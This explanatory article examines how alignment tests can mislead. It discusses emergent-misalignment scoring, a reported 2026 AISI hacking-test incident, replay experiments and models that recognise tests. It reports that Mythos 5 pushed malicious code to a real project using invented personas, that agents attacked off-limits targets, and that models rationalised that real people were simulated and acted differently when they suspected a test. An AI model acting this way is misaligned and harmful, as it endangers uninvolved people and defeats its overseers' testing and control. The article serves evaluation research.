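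With only eight questions, one or two can change the score a lot. A score of 37.5% could come from a model that always gives misaligned answers to three of the questions and never to the other five, or from a model that misbehaves 37.5% of the time on every subject.

The reader also argued that the follow-up got its higher rates by making the training more like the test. A model trained on bad medical advice has practised answering plain English questions with bad advice, and the test also consists of plain English requests for advice. Going from insecure code to bad relationship advice is a bigger step, and the reader took the low rates for code as evidence of how hard that step is.

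Turner and colleagues replied that the disagreement was about definitions. They treat medicine and crime as different domains, so a model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then suggests that a user murder her husband has generalised far. They also pointed to OpenAI's finding that training a model on examples of reward hacking made it more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. In their own sports-trained model, 90% of the misaligned answers weren't about sport. They had already conceded in the original post that the score doesn't directly measure how broad the misalignment is, and that several of the questions invite answers about money.

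The finding still holds despite this objection, because one clearly unrelated question is enough to show that the effect of the training spread beyond its subject. But the 40% is a result for these eight questions. A different eight could produce a very different figure, so the 40% doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in general.

The test also follows the default setup, except in its scoring. OpenAI's result suggests that emergent misalignment can affect a model's actions as well as its answers, but a score on the eight questions doesn't show how many tasks an agent would sabotage, or whether the model would answer the same way in Hindi. A refusal test might miss the misalignment. The reader who criticised the questions also predicted that training on harmful answers to innocent questions wouldn't make a model comply with harmful requests it had refused before.

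### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found serious misconduct in an agent without asking it any questions. In July 2026, the institute was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

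Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

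The conditions made misconduct easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the model not to deceive outsiders, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 runs with such a mistake, Mythos 5 tried to attack a part of the network that the instructions put off limits. The mistake doesn't explain all of the misconduct, because AISI saw similar conduct in runs with correct instructions.

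### Replaying the attack with more information

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, telling the model that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. AISI introduced the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

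A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long agent tasks the software periodically has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

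The researchers used each edited summary in two kinds of runs. In some, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns, and another model made up the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as continuing. The 95% interval is about 86% to 100%, so the clarifications can't have helped much.

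A direct ban worked far better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed an instruction to leave the maintainer alone, but without one it ignored facts that should have been enough to stop it. Three violations of an explicit ban are still worrying, although developers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might take it more seriously.

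### How the question affects the answer

Five other models also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it so often suspected it was in a simulation.

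The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight at most in Mythos 5.1 and the two OpenAI models. A question that mentions harm to a real person may itself prompt the cautious answer. So for three of the six models that attacked, a different short question would have led to a different conclusion about whether the model acts against its own judgement.

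A question can also make a model consider something it would otherwise ignore. In the runs where models attacked, they mentioned possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the rest, nothing in their written reasoning shows that they considered it. This fits the *SameFact* experiment, in which a safety-relevant fact had more influence when the software stopped the model and asked for a decision. These results differ from the cases in which models refused in words while making a forbidden tool call, because here the safe answer and the harmful action came from separate runs.

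When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments from models' answers, all concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a simulation, although many human developers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, although it really was 2026.

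Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They note that less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But a model that more often concludes that the maintainer is simulated has more occasions to give bad reasons for it, so the error count partly measures how often each model got the answer wrong. They acknowledge that their explanation in terms of training is indirect, because they didn't have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

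### A hundred other scenarios

All the replays start in the middle of one attack, when the model has already settled on a plan. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but that the model almost never stopped once it had begun an attack. So the same clarifications might have worked better at the beginning of the task.

To test whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, Järviniemi and colleagues had a language model simulate 100 other hacking challenges. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an unrelated project. They also examined the models' reasoning in runs where they made no such attempt.

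| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
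| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5's score may reflect its skill more than its restraint, as with the phone agents that looked safe because they tapped in the wrong place. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because the model reached its text limit before the test ended in 153 of 200 runs.

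GPT-5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 frequently continued the original attack in the replays, but in the new scenarios they tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. Part of the difference is in the scoring, since preparing an attack was enough to count in the replays. The replays also started each model in the middle of an attack. Two realistic tests of the same misconduct therefore gave quite different impressions of the same model, so realistic tests can mislead as well as short questions.

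Both tests used hacking challenges with the hacking filters switched off, so neither shows what the models would do in ordinary office work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other real incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These also happened during hacking tests, all built by one company that had told the models they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

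That search suggests that such incidents are rare, but the 481 million transcripts included fewer than 481 million opportunities for one. Most showed no sign of internet access, which a model would need to attack an outside system. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged.

### Models that recognise a test

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the hundred scenarios, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test.

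Suppose a model suspects an alignment test in a share $t$ of runs, and misbehaves at rate $m_1$ in those runs and at rate $m_0$ in the others. The test then measures

$$\text{observed rate} = t\,m_1 + (1-t)\,m_0$$

Suppose a hypothetical model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 20% of runs otherwise. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the observed rate of misbehavior is 19.6%. If its successor suspects a test in 90% of runs but is otherwise identical, the observed rate is 2%. The rate has fallen almost tenfold, but users are no safer when the model doesn't suspect a test.

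Researchers could report the two rates separately only if they knew which runs belonged in each group, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers, though it had raised the idea itself in only 2% of runs. The question may have suggested the idea, so the true share of runs in which the model suspected a test could lie between the two figures or outside them.

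Researchers can also look for suspicion by reading a model's internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results from this method on its automated audits, which resemble the open-ended ones in its research with AI agents. A judge model found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell how much to adjust the audit scores.

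Suspicion that a test is fake can also make it exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its target is imaginary may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how well its 32% figure predicts its behavior on the real internet, though they point out that the attacks broke the task's rules either way.

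A one-line request for a phishing email is easy to recognise as a test. A long task with tools should be more convincing, but it also gives a capable model more to check. In AISI's simulations, models examined security certificates and looked for inconsistencies in what their tools returned. Making the simulations more realistic can remove some of these clues, but hacking challenges normally take place in simulated networks, so a model has good reason to suspect a test however well researchers build it.

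Models also mistake real situations for simulations outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. In July, Mythos 5 treated real people as characters while on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count misconduct as evidence of a problem even when the model says its target is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Mythos 5's 60% is therefore strong evidence that the model had a problem, while Opus 5.5's 0% is weaker evidence that Anthropic has fixed it.
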